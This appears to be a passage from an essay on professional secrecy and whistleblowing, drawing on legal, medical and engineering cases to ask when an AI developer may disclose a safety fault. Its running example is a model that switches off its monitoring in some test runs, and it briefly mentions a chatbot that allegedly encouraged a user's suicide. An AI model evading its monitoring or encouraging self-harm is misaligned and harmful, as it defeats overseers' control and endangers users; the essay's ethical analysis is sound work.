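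Russell prefers the filtering model, on which a role excludes some reasons and lets others through. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason to disregard other reasons an exclusionary reason. In Raz's example, a soldier ordered to take a tradesman's van obeys without deciding whether the order is wise, but he should refuse an order to torture the owner. An AI developer told to stay silent might likewise have to disregard her own view of the company's product strategy, or her belief that a rival deserves to know its plans. Russell offers no general formula for what a role can exclude, but a safety tester who had to disregard danger to customers could not do her job. Her role could even exclude reasons that matter to her managers. Just as Keen ignored the isotope shortage, she may have to ignore the cost of a delayed release when she writes up her results.

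Some filters are optional. Russell's example is the tobacco lobbyist in the satirical film *Thank You for Smoking*, who distracts audiences from the harm cigarettes do. His role permits him to set that harm aside but does not require him to, so he stays within his rights and still deserves criticism. Executives who decide whether to announce a fault are often in the same position. If they have discretion to tell customers, they cannot say their role forced them to keep quiet. The tester, who has received an explicit order, has a better excuse than the people who gave it.

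Keen's case differs from the tester's because Parliament already knew about both the generators and the isotopes, so Keen could leave the weighing to Parliament. Russell notes that the case might look different if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly. When an AI developer stays silent about a danger, the people who might weigh it against the benefits do not know about it. The argument for keeping to a narrow job is much weaker if doing so also prevents other people from doing their jobs.

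Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, doubts that whistleblowing must involve a conflict between a person's role and morality. Collins distinguishes a role's fundamental demands from those an organisation imposes, and argues that an employee can have a duty to challenge the imposed demands by appealing to the fundamental ones. If the tester's fundamental task is to get dangerous faults dealt with, reporting one could fulfil her role. But Collins also explains why deference is often sensible. In a large organisation, nobody knows exactly what everyone else is doing, and an employee may have good reason to trust that the organisation as a whole behaves decently. The tester may not know whether another team has already told the regulator. If she asks and learns that nobody has, or that the company habitually suppresses such results, she has less reason to defer.

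### Lawyers and the secrets of their clients

Criminal defence is the strongest case for a role that demands silence. Wasserstrom had general doubts about lawyers' conduct but thought such a role justified there. A defendant may lose his liberty, the state has vast resources to prosecute him, and the trial is a contest in which the other side has its own advocate. Luban also reserves full partisanship mainly for criminal defence, where it protects a weak individual against a powerful state.

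The best-known test of this view began in 1973, when Robert Garrow attacked a group of campers in upstate New York and murdered one of them. Garrow told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two other teenagers, and he told them where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers found and photographed the bodies but told nobody. Police were still investigating the disappearances, and the victims' parents, some of whom knew Armani, begged him for information. The lawyers hinted to the prosecution that they could help with two unsolved cases in return for a lighter sentence, but the prosecution refused. At trial, Garrow admitted the killings to support an insanity plea. The jury convicted him of murder, and the lawyers revealed that they had known about the other killings for months.

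The case, which lawyers now call the Buried Bodies or Lake Pleasant case, outraged the public. Armani and Belge received hate mail and death threats. Prosecutors charged Belge with failing to report a dead body, but he was not convicted, and the trial judge praised his commitment to his client. Armani later argued that if clients cannot speak freely to their lawyers, "you have no real justice system".

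Luban defends the lawyers' silence with the four-step chain, in which confidentiality makes an adequate defence possible and adequate defence protects people against the state. Wasserman replies that an anonymous tip could have ended the families' uncertainty without making other clients distrust their lawyers. Russell leans towards thinking that Armani and Belge were obliged to stay silent, but calls the case hard. *Are Legal Ethics Ethical?* (Galoob and Li, 2013), a survey experiment, found that lawyers' confidentiality rules depart from lay people's moral judgements. This suggests that the anger was more than a reaction to one gruesome case, but lay people can be wrong about what a fair trial needs.

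Armani's argument depends on where the secret came from. Garrow might never have revealed where the bodies were if he had expected his lawyers to tell the police, so a rule requiring disclosure could have left the families no better informed. An AI company might similarly say that it would run fewer tests, or write down fewer results, if employees could reveal the results. There is some truth in this, but companies have other reasons to test, whereas a defendant has no comparable need to confess to old murders. Companies need to find faults to repair them, and laws such as SB 53 require the largest ones to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

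In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, the secret concerned someone who was still alive, a teenager named Spaulding who was badly injured in a car accident and sued the driver of the car he had been riding in. A doctor who examined him for the defence found a dangerous bulge in his aorta, called an aneurysm, that his own doctors had missed. According to the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably, the defence lawyer told neither Spaulding's side nor his own clients. The parties settled, and about two years later an army medical examination revealed the aneurysm and led to immediate surgery.

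Spaulding then asked the courts to set the settlement aside, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a decision in his favour in 1962. The court found no rule requiring the defence to tell him about the aneurysm during negotiations. But he had been a minor, so the settlement had needed a judge's approval. StudyBuddy Pro's *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a summary for law students, notes that nobody had told the court that approved it about the aneurysm.

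The defence lawyer's silence is harder to excuse than Armani's because Spaulding could have died as a result. It is also doubtful that the lawyer's duty to his clients required it, since he never asked them whether they wanted Spaulding warned. An AI developer should likewise ask her managers for permission to disclose before concluding that her role forbids it.

Current legal ethics treats the two cases differently. The American Bar Association, the main national organisation of lawyers, publishes model rules that states adapt into binding ones. Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) allows a lawyer to reveal a client's information when she reasonably believes it necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Garrow's victims were already dead, so the exception would not have covered Armani and Belge. It would have allowed a lawyer to disclose the threat to Spaulding's life two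 years earlier. The model rule permits disclosure but does not require it, contrary to Russell's description, though some states make it compulsory.

Harm can be reasonably certain without being immediate. The Association's official comment gives the example of a client who accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that people who drink the water will become seriously ill and disclosure is needed to reduce that risk. An AI developer who learned that a model running a water plant was concealing contamination could disclose it under this standard. The tester with the 6 failures in 200 runs could not, because she has no evidence that anyone will be physically hurt. If AI developers owed their employers the secrecy that lawyers owe clients, this exception would not let her tell even a regulator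 about the failures.

### Whether an AI company has an opponent and a judge

A trial limits the damage that a lawyer's silence can do. The other side has its own lawyer and can gather its own evidence, and a judge enforces the rules. AskPhilosophers compares lawyers to footballers, who produce a good match by trying to win, provided that they do not bribe the referee. It treats harm to innocent third parties as a separate problem, because they may have nobody to represent them.

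At an AI company, nobody with equal access to its tests and systems has the job of arguing for outsiders. Unlike a criminal defendant, who is weaker than the state prosecuting him, the company has the advantage, because it knows test results that it keeps from customers and the public. Even a capable opponent may miss what the other side knows, as Spaulding's doctors did. A customer who managed to recreate the tester's exact conditions and ran the model 20 times would have only about a 46% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs in 3% of runs.

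A defender of the company could answer that markets and regulators serve as the opponent and the judge. Rivals have a commercial interest in exposing a bad product, customers can leave, and security researchers and journalists look for faults without anyone's permission. Anyone hurt by a model can sue, and a real opposing lawyer can then ask a court to make the company hand over its records. Elected legislators decide what companies must report, so an employee who reveals more than the law requires replaces their judgement with her own. Wasserstrom considered a similar argument, that lawyers who followed their private views of what the law should permit would turn a democracy into "an oligarchy of lawyers".

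Some evidence supports this reply, since outsiders were the first to reveal both the wiki edits and the Hugging Face attack. But outsiders could not have found a fault that appeared only in a company's own tests, and a lawsuit comes too late for the person whose injury prompted it.

Russell discusses the business ethicist Joseph Heath, who argues that people in business may set aside many ordinary moral concerns because competition makes markets efficient. On Heath's view, a manager may cut prices even if this ruins a family-run shop, but may not agree with rivals to keep prices high, because price-fixing defeats the purpose of a market. Heath also tolerates some departures from ordinary honesty. But a company that hides a serious safety fault prevents customers from choosing the safer product, which damages the market much as price-fixing does. The best defence of hard-nosed business conduct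 therefore gives little support to hiding such faults.

Regulators are closer to the judge's role, but under current rules they often hear only from the company. The tester's result might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, since it came from a test and nobody has been hurt. A legislature's failure to require a report is also weak evidence that it wants the matter kept secret, because legislators may not know that such faults occur. The tester also differs from a lawyer in whose decision she would override. A lawyer who betrays a client pre-empts a public decision by a judge and jury, but a tester who speaks out after being told to stay silent overrides a private decision by her managers.

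The reply would be much stronger if an independent inspector could examine the company's models, question its staff without managers present and order repairs. The tester could then give her results to the inspector, who would hear both sides and decide whether to publish them more widely. Her silence towards the press would then resemble Keen's refusal to do Parliament's job. Without such an inspector, she may be the only person outside management who knows about the fault and has no commercial reason to hide it.

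## Confidentiality in medicine and its exceptions

Doctors, like lawyers, sometimes learn in confidence that other people are in danger, but medical consultations have no opposing side or judge. The medical profession and the courts have therefore had to work out when a doctor may, or must, tell someone else. Their answers are an imperfect model for AI developers because doctors keep secrets about their patients, while AI companies ask their staff to keep secrets about the company's own product.

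### Why doctors keep secrets

In *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok examined what justifies professional secrecy. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* summarises her grounds for it as a person's control over private information, respect for relationships, the promise of silence, and the benefit to society.

People need control over personal information to protect their privacy and avoid harm. A patient may lose her job if her employer learns about her depression. An AI company has no private life, so this reason for confidentiality does not apply to its test results. The people in its records, such as users whose conversations it stores, need this protection, but the company can usually remove their details and still describe a fault.

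Respect for relationships explains why people may share secrets as well as keep them. Friends could hardly confide in each other if anyone who asked had a right to hear what they said. Similarly, an engineer will admit a mistake more readily in a meeting if nobody publishes the minutes. That is a reason to keep her name out of an incident report, but not to suppress the incident.

Of the reasons for medical confidentiality, the doctor's promise applies most directly to AI developers, most of whom have signed a pledge of silence and so given up part of their freedom to act. But a patient reveals a secret because the doctor has promised to keep it, whereas an AI company often learns of a fault only because its employee found it. The developer's pledge also binds only the employee, and whether a contract to hide a danger binds anyone is a separate legal question.

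Bok's remaining reason for confidentiality gives professional secrecy more weight than ordinary loyalty. Sick people seek help and tell the truth about themselves only if they trust doctors to keep it private, and everyone benefits when they get help. This reason doesn't apply to an AI company that hides a fault, because the company isn't seeking help. The nearest parallel is a company that reports an incident to a regulator, or an employee who reports her own error to a safety team. Either might disclose more if the recipient kept the report private, which is one possible defence of California's decision to exempt incident reports from its public records law. But that defence applies only after a company has reported an incident, so it doesn't justify the company in staying silent.

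Bok also noticed that new professions adopt a duty of confidentiality partly to strengthen their claim to professional status. A secrecy rule can therefore benefit professionals more than the people who confide in them.

### When a doctor may tell someone else

The best-known exception comes from California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a university psychologist, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a hospital. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody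 warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) the Supreme Court of California allowed their claim over the failure to warn to go ahead, without deciding whether the therapists had been negligent. The law does not normally require people to warn others about a third person's conduct, but the court thought a therapist's relationship with a patient was close enough to create a duty. On confidentiality, it wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Under the ruling, a therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

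The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists are bad at predicting violence and expect it far too often. The majority replied that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because others might save lives. Justice Mosk accepted the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He would not have held a therapist liable for failing to predict violence, since the profession could not do so reliably.

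The ruling also bears on employees whose managers have closed a matter. The Supreme Court of California gave Moore immunity for not continuing to press for Poddar's confinement, and said that a duty to prevail over one's superior would be onerous. But it let the failure-to-warn claim proceed against both Moore and Powelson. By analogy, the tester in the invented case would not have to overrule her managers, but their decision would not automatically cancel any duty she had to people outside the company. The analogy is limited because Powelson had forbidden confinement, while the tester's managers have forbidden the disclosure itself.

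In one English case, a psychiatrist disclosed a report that his client wanted kept confidential. The client, known as W, had shot seven people, killing five, and had thrown home-made bombs from his car. The courts sent him to a secure hospital without a time limit. In 1987 his solicitors hired the psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to write a report that might help him win release or a transfer to less secure conditions. Egdell found that W had a long-standing interest in explosives that W's own doctors had not properly explored, and he advised against a transfer. W withdrew his application and told his solicitors not to show the report to anyone. Egdell asked them for permission to send it to the hospital. When they refused, he sent it anyway and pressed for a copy to go to the Home Office, the government department responsible for W's detention.

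W sued for breach of confidence and lost. In *W v. Egdell* (1989), the Court of Appeal weighed the public interest in professional secrecy against the public interest in safety from violence. Lord Justice Bingham thought that anyone deciding whether to release a man who had killed several people needed adequate information about the risk. A psychiatrist who reasonably feared a decision made without it was entitled to explain his concerns to the responsible authorities, but not to sell his report to a newspaper or gossip about it with friends.

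W's barrister argued that Egdell should have disclosed only the crucial paragraph. Bingham disagreed, because nobody can evaluate an expert's opinion without the facts behind it. Similarly, an AI regulator who learned only that "a monitoring fault exists" could not tell whether the fault was trivial or serious, so the tester would need to include her figures and test conditions.

Egdell was more like an outside auditor than an employee. A company chooses and pays its auditor, and may want to shelve an unfavourable report. By the Court of Appeal's reasoning, an auditor who found a grave danger could have good grounds to tell a regulator, but not the press. The comparison is weaker where no authority has to approve a model's release, because the auditor might then have nobody to tell who needs the facts for an upcoming decision.

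Current professional guidance differs on whether doctors are permitted or expected to disclose confidential information to protect others. The American Medical Association says that physicians "may" disclose information without consent when there is a reasonable probability that a patient will inflict serious physical harm on identifiable people. Physicians should tell someone able to reduce the threat and disclose no more than necessary. In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* allows disclosure where silence may expose others to "a risk of death or serious harm". Doctors must weigh that risk against the harm disclosure could do to the patient and to trust in the profession. If the risk outweighs the case for confidentiality, they "should disclose relevant information promptly to an appropriate person or authority".

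The American wording, like the model rule for lawyers, would not cover the tester's result. The British wording does not require the doctor to identify a particular victim, so it might cover the result if, for instance, a hospital relied on the monitoring to catch dangerous errors. Both thresholds are high to protect a sick person who had to reveal something intimate to get help, but that reason hardly applies to the tester's employer. An AI company's claim to secrecy about its own product is weaker on most of Bok's grounds, so a lesser danger should override it.

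### Whether exceptions make people safer

Some critics think that even the narrow medical exceptions are a mistake. Kipnis (2003), in *In Defense of Absolute Confidentiality*, accepts that doctors must help prevent harm to others, and argues that reporting patients is a bad way to do it:

1. Doctors who would report some threats must tell patients so in advance, because otherwise their promise of confidentiality is fraudulent.
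2. Patients who would accept a report can give permission for it, so the doctor needs no exception to the rule.
3. Patients who would not accept a report will hide their plans or stay away, so the doctor will have nothing to report.
4. Under an unconditional promise, some of these patients would talk, and the doctor could treat them, or persuade them to give up their weapons or enter a hospital.
5. Therefore a rule with exceptions protects fewer people than a rule without them.

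On this view, a doctor may occasionally know of a planned attack, fail to talk the patient out of it and still be right not to call the police. Kipnis thinks such a doctor would feel guilty but would have done nothing wrong, because the rule of confidentiality saves more lives overall.

The argument's weak point is that it divides patients into those who would consent and those who would stay silent. People in distress do not always plan what they say. Some will forget the warning, some will doubt that the doctor means it, and others may half hope that somebody will stop them. A reporting rule can protect the people these patients threaten. Whether it prevents more deaths than it causes depends on how many patients fall into each group, which cannot be determined from first principles.

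The argument also fits some kinds of information better than others. Duncan and Newson (2006), in *Clinical Genetics and the Problem With Unqualified Confidentiality*, call Kipnis's case persuasive but find difficulties in applying it to genetics. One evident difference is that a genetic test can reveal a danger to a patient's relatives that the patient never knew about and so could not have chosen to hide. Fear of disclosure might still deter people from taking the test. Kipnis limits his argument to adults who seek treatment voluntarily, excluding independent medical evaluations and patients in custody, so he does not have to condemn Egdell.

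In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, the economist Griffin Edwards (2011) tested how warning laws affected killings. American states had reacted to *Tarasoff* at different times and in different ways. Some required therapists to warn, others only allowed it, and a few had no rule. Edwards used this variation to compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, with data from 1981 to 2003. His model controlled for fixed differences between states, nationwide changes in each year, and each state's own trend, as well as unemployment, police spending, drug deaths and many other factors.

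Homicides were about 5% higher under mandatory laws than the model predicted without them. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014), the published version, puts the increase at 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people. In the earlier version, the effect was about 7 percentage points larger when Edwards excluded killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws affected patients who threatened people they knew. Laws that only allowed a warning had no statistically significant effect. The duty-to-warn laws generally did not predict car theft, larceny or robbery, which makes it less likely that the states that passed them just had rising crime of every kind.

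This gives Kipnis some support, but Edwards had no records of what happened between therapists and patients, so he could not tell whether the laws had silenced patients, kept them from seeking help or led therapists to turn dangerous ones away. In one survey he cites, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. He warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

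Classifying states' laws as mandatory was also partly a matter of judgement. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, report that a later survey by Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while another group of researchers had counted 27. Edwards included states whose courts had only indicated that they would adopt the duty in a suitable case. His results changed little when he put these states in a separate category in some of his models.

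The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the UK. If the American share were the same, and this group committed all the extra killings, a 5% rise in total homicides would mean that the group killed 50% more people. Edwards points out that the affected group is larger, since it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. Even so, the effect is very large for a rule that many patients may never have heard of.

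If Edwards is right, a legal duty to disclose can backfire when it makes the only people who have the information afraid to share it. This result is more relevant to people who confide in a chatbot than to faults that a company's own staff find, since companies must test their products anyway.

How a therapist gives a warning also matters. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that warnings did not harm the therapist's relationship with the patient, and sometimes helped it, when the two discussed the warning first, but damaged it when they did not. An AI developer who intends to approach a regulator could likewise tell her managers first, unless they would use the time to destroy evidence or punish her.

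### Researchers under contract to drug companies

Medical researchers have faced a dilemma much closer to the AI developer's, in which the secret belonged to a company and concerned its own product. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, studied the drug deferiprone in patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. These patients need regular transfusions, which gradually overload their organs with iron. The standard drug for removing the iron had to be infused over many hours, while deferiprone came as a pill. In 1993 Olivieri signed a trial contract with the drug company Apotex that allowed it to forbid her to disclose the results until a year after the trial ended.

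By 1996 Olivieri had found signs that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, which would leave them with dangerous levels of iron. Apotex disputed her reading of the data. She took the matter to the hospital's research ethics board, whose chair told her to inform the patients. In May 1996 Apotex ended the trials and threatened legal action if she disclosed the risk. She told her patients and the regulators anyway. The next year she concluded that the drug might also be scarring patients' livers and disclosed that too, despite further legal threats.

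A review that the hospital commissioned in 1998 criticised how Olivieri had reported the liver risk. Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie disagreed in *The Olivieri Report* (2001), an independent inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers. They found that she had acted properly, that Apotex should not have tried to stop her, and that the hospital and the University of Toronto had failed to support her effectively. At the time, the university was discussing a large donation with Apotex. Ontario's medical regulator also cleared Olivieri in 2001.

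Olivieri's findings about the drug were disputed. Ian Wanless and colleagues reported in *Blood* in 2002 that they had found no progressive liver scarring in patients on long-term deferiprone. Regulators approved the drug in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011, for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. If her warning was mistaken, it could have led some patients to give up a pill they would take and return to infusions they would skip. Olivieri still had a duty to tell her trial patients what she had found, because they were taking the drug and had to decide whether to continue. Apotex was free to give them its own view of the evidence.

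The tester is in a weaker position than Olivieri in one respect, because customers have not put themselves in her care as patients do. Olivieri first went to a body within her institution that had authority over safety, and it supported her. The same first step would suit an AI developer, but most have no equivalent of an ethics board that can tell them to inform the people at risk even if the company objects.

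Betty Dong's case involved money more than danger. In 1987 Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's maker, later called Boots Pharmaceuticals, paid for the study and presumably hoped to show that its drug was better. The contract barred her from publishing the results without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990 she had found that all four drugs were equivalent by US Food and Drug Administration standards.

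Boots attacked Dong's methods. The university investigated and found only minor, easily corrected problems. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted her article after peer review, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication. Boots had threatened to sue, and university lawyers had told her she would have to defend herself without the university's help. Boots employees then published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion. The journal printed Dong's article in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the dispute and the company's new owner had dropped its opposition. Her team estimated that switching to the cheaper drugs could save American patients $356 million a year.

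The company's criticism had some basis, because thyroid specialists continued to argue about whether the official test of equivalence was strict enough. But it could have made that criticism in a reply to her article. Instead, it used the contract to keep her results out of print while its employees published an interpretation that favoured Synthroid. An AI company would do something similar if it published a reassuring summary of a safety test and forbade the people who ran the test to correct it.

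Dong had less reason than Olivieri to break her contract. Patients on Synthroid overpaid for several years for a drug that worked, which is much less serious than losing protection against iron overload. Yet their contracts restricted both researchers in much the same way, because neither distinguished results that threatened sales from results that threatened lives. An AI company's confidentiality agreement may have the same defect, in which case an employee can't tell from her contract alone which kind of information she holds.

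### Duties to speak

Doctors also have duties to give people information, and these are closer to what an AI company owes its customers. Before treatment, a doctor must explain the risks so that the patient can decide whether to accept them. The UK Supreme Court set out the modern British test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a short woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not tell her that diabetic mothers face a 9–10% chance of the baby's shoulders becoming stuck during birth. Her son's shoulders did become stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

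The court held that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Many doctors could previously defend their silence by showing that responsible colleagues would also have said nothing.

If AI companies had to meet the same standard, they could not defend leaving a fault out of a product description by showing that their rivals do the same. A customer who lets the tester's model move money between accounts would care a great deal that it can switch off its monitoring, while one who uses it to draft birthday greetings would hardly care. The company should tell the first customer about the fault before she relies on the monitoring, but it need not send both customers the same notice.

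American rules for federally supported medical research also generally require researchers to promise to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. The tester's customers are in a similar position because they agreed to use the model before she discovered the fault.

When an unexpected incident causes significant harm, the duty of candour requires a health organisation to tell the patient promptly, explain what it knows, apologise and follow up in writing. England made this a legal duty in 2014, after an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, and Scotland and Wales later introduced their own versions. Fear of liability is a common excuse for silence, but an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of legal liability.

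British doctors and nurses also have an individual professional duty of candour. Under their regulators' joint guidance of 2015, they must be open with patients when things go wrong and must not prevent colleagues from raising concerns. This division between organisational and individual duties is useful for AI because the organisation must investigate and inform people, while its managers are personally answerable if they silence staff. Engineering codes go further by putting public safety ahead of the client from the start.

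The duty of candour would not settle the tester's case, since nobody has yet come to harm. Under the joint guidance, doctors judge whether to tell patients about near misses, because some patients would want to know and others would only become anxious. The duty better fits OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, which needed to know what the company's agents had done on their systems even if its investigation was unfinished.

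### Chatbot users who plan violence

In 2026 a mass shooting in Canada raised the question of whether AI companies have a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that OpenAI had suspended an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of disturbing conversations. Its staff considered telling the authorities but decided against it because they saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province's premier suggested that OpenAI might have been able to prevent the attack.

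This debate is about what users say in confidence. When OpenAI decides whether to report a conversation, it weighs the user's privacy against the safety of others, much as a therapist does. No user's privacy is at stake when it decides whether to reveal that its own model evades monitoring. A rule requiring companies to report dangerous users would therefore not require them to disclose dangerous models, and good reasons for protecting users' conversations do not justify keeping a model's risks secret.

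Lior favours a narrow duty to warn or protect. Twenty-nine American states already require therapists to do this, and another 17 permit it. Users of a general-purpose chatbot have weaker legal rights to confidentiality than patients, so Lior thinks a company would have less reason than a therapist to stay silent. The Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor, asked in the *New York Times* whether the therapist's obligation should apply where people use a chatbot as a substitute for therapy. OpenAI's founder had used the same comparison to argue that conversations with AI might deserve the same privacy protection as conversations with therapists, but that protection has exceptions, as *Tarasoff* shows.

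The main practical difficulty is the number of users. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. A detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others would also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. Staff could review the conversations before calling the police, but they would know less about each person than a therapist does, and many people write violent fiction or say things in anger. The therapists in *Tarasoff* could also identify the intended victim, but a company often cannot.

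OpenAI's requirement that a risk be immediate would reduce false alarms, but it is a poor way to identify who will eventually attack. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened about eight months after the suspension. Johnson and colleagues found that commentators on the therapists' duty interpret "imminent" as anything from a few days to several months. Some commentators advise therapists to focus on whether the patient is capable of carrying out the threat, for example because of a history of violence. A company could also consider this, but it would seldom have the records to judge.

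A legal duty could also discourage users from confiding in a chatbot that could have urged them to seek help, just as Kipnis predicts that patients will confide less in doctors. Users who fear a report may instead switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees what they write. Companies might also monitor less to avoid learning anything they would have to act on. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, but worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to monitor everyone and let governments misuse the data collected. Given Edwards's results, legislators would do better to begin by permitting reports and requiring them only for explicit and credible threats against people the company can identify.

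Some cases involve both a user's confidences and the company's secrets. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Gavalas's messages were private, but Gemini's replies and Google's response to the flags are facts about the product and its safeguards. Without identifying any user, Google could tell a regulator how often its staff take no action after repeated flags. OpenAI could likewise publish its threshold for calling the police and the number of cases that fall just short of it.

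## Engineers' duty to put public safety first

American engineers put public safety first and keep their clients' secrets only as far as safety allows, whereas doctors promise secrecy and make exceptions when someone is in danger. Engineers are also closer to AI developers because their secrets usually concern something they designed or inspected, not a patient's private life. Most AI developers hold no engineering licence and need not follow the engineers' code, but they have similar conflicts with employers over dangerous products.

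### What the code requires

The best-known American code comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose current version dates from July 2019. Engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and must also act as "faithful agents or trustees" for each employer or client. Three rules matter when these duties conflict:

- **Section II.1.a** applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property". She must then tell her employer or client, and any other suitable authority.
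- **Section II.1.c** forbids her to reveal information without the client's or employer's consent, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code".
- **Section III.4** forbids her to disclose confidential information about a client's or employer's business affairs or technical processes without consent. It contains no exception.

Section II.1.a requires an overruled engineer to notify the authorities, so the exception in II.1.c releases her from secrecy when she does. Section III.4 still seems to forbid this disclosure. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of engineers that interprets the code, resolves the conflict by reading the sections together and giving priority to the duty to protect public safety, which the code calls "paramount".

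Engineers must also avoid statements that omit a material fact. So even when they are allowed to keep a client's secret, they must not protect it with a misleading reassurance.

The code applies to individuals rather than firms because, as NSPE explains, people perform professional services and set the policies of businesses. An engineer who manages other engineers therefore cannot excuse an order to hide a danger by saying that the company gave it.

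Kipnis objected that a doctor who would report some threats must either warn patients of this beforehand or deceive them. The Board approved of an engineer who gives new clients that warning, and NSPE noted that the law does not protect an engineer's confidences as it protects a lawyer's. Some clients may then hide things, as Kipnis would predict. But an engineer can inspect a beam without relying on what the client says, while a doctor has no such way to discover a patient's plans.

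### How the Board has applied the code

The Board gives opinions on real and hypothetical cases to guide engineers. In Case 76-4, from NSPE's *Knowledge of Information Damaging to Client's Interest* (1976), a manufacturer needed a permit to discharge waste into a body of water and hired an engineer, Doe, to help persuade the state that the water would still meet state standards. Doe concluded that it would not, and that a remedy would be very expensive. The company paid him in full, ended his contract and told him not to write a report. Doe then learned that the company had presented data at a public hearing to show that it met the standards.

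The Board ruled that Doe had to report his findings to the state authority. It presumed that breaking a legal minimum standard harms the public, so Doe did not have to show that anyone would fall ill. It also found that reporting would not disclose the client's business affairs or technical processes. That is hard to accept, since the client had paid for the findings and stood to lose a great deal if they came out. A better justification is that officials were about to make a decision based on misleading data, much as in the case of Dr Egdell.

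Case 82-5, in NSPE's *Whistleblowing* (1982), involved wasted money, not danger. An engineer at a defence contractor complained that a subcontractor's designs would cause excessive cost and delay. His managers rejected the complaint, placed a critical memorandum in his file and put him on three months' probation. The Board found that he had no duty to continue his campaign or report the matter, but had a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience". It warned that he might lose his job.

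Engineers have a duty to report a danger to public health even if they could be fired for it. In Case 88-6, a city engineer found that a sewage plant could not handle the waste from local food factories. Her boss ordered her to discuss the problem only with him, and removed her responsibility for the plant after she told other city officials. The opinion, reprinted in TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, concludes that she should have gone to the state authorities once she was "reasonably certain" that the city would not act and judged that there was a "probable danger" to the public.

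In NSPE's *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989), its opinion on Case 89-7, the Board ruled that an engineer should have reported safety violations to the public authorities even though his client had required him to keep his report confidential. The client, who was selling a 60-year-old apartment building, had hired him to examine its structure. The structure was sound, but the client confided that the electrical and mechanical systems broke safety codes. He planned to sell the building without repairing them. The engineer was not a specialist in those systems, but he realised that the defects could injure residents. He told the client so and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but told nobody else.

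In Case 90-5, tenants sued their landlord over defects that made their building less pleasant to use. The landlord's lawyer hired an engineer as an expert witness, who found structural faults he considered an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he did. NSPE's Board held that he should have told both the tenants and the authorities directly. On similar facts, the court in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* had not imposed such a duty on the defence, which knew about a young man's aneurysm and did not tell him.

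The Board took the same view even when the client had promised to repair the danger. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy* (Case 98-9), a designer discovered that severe but not unusual winds could bring down his finished building. The client agreed to repairs lasting several months but wanted to keep them secret to avoid panic. The Board called the fear of panic legitimate but found that it did not justify keeping thousands of endangered people uninformed. It said the designer should have told the client that he would inform the authorities unless the client promptly did so. The Board also criticised the city engineer, who knew about the flaw and kept quiet.

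Later rulings gave more weight to whether a danger was imminent. In Case 07-3, from NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*, an engineer hired by a warranty company found that the builder of a prefabricated building had designed its roof for a snow load of 40 pounds per square foot, although the local code had required 80 since 2000. Neither the builder nor the warranty company thought any action was needed. Because winter was still months away, the Board let the engineer first give the builder a reasonable time to contact local officials. If the builder did not, the engineer could contact them himself, and then state officials if necessary.

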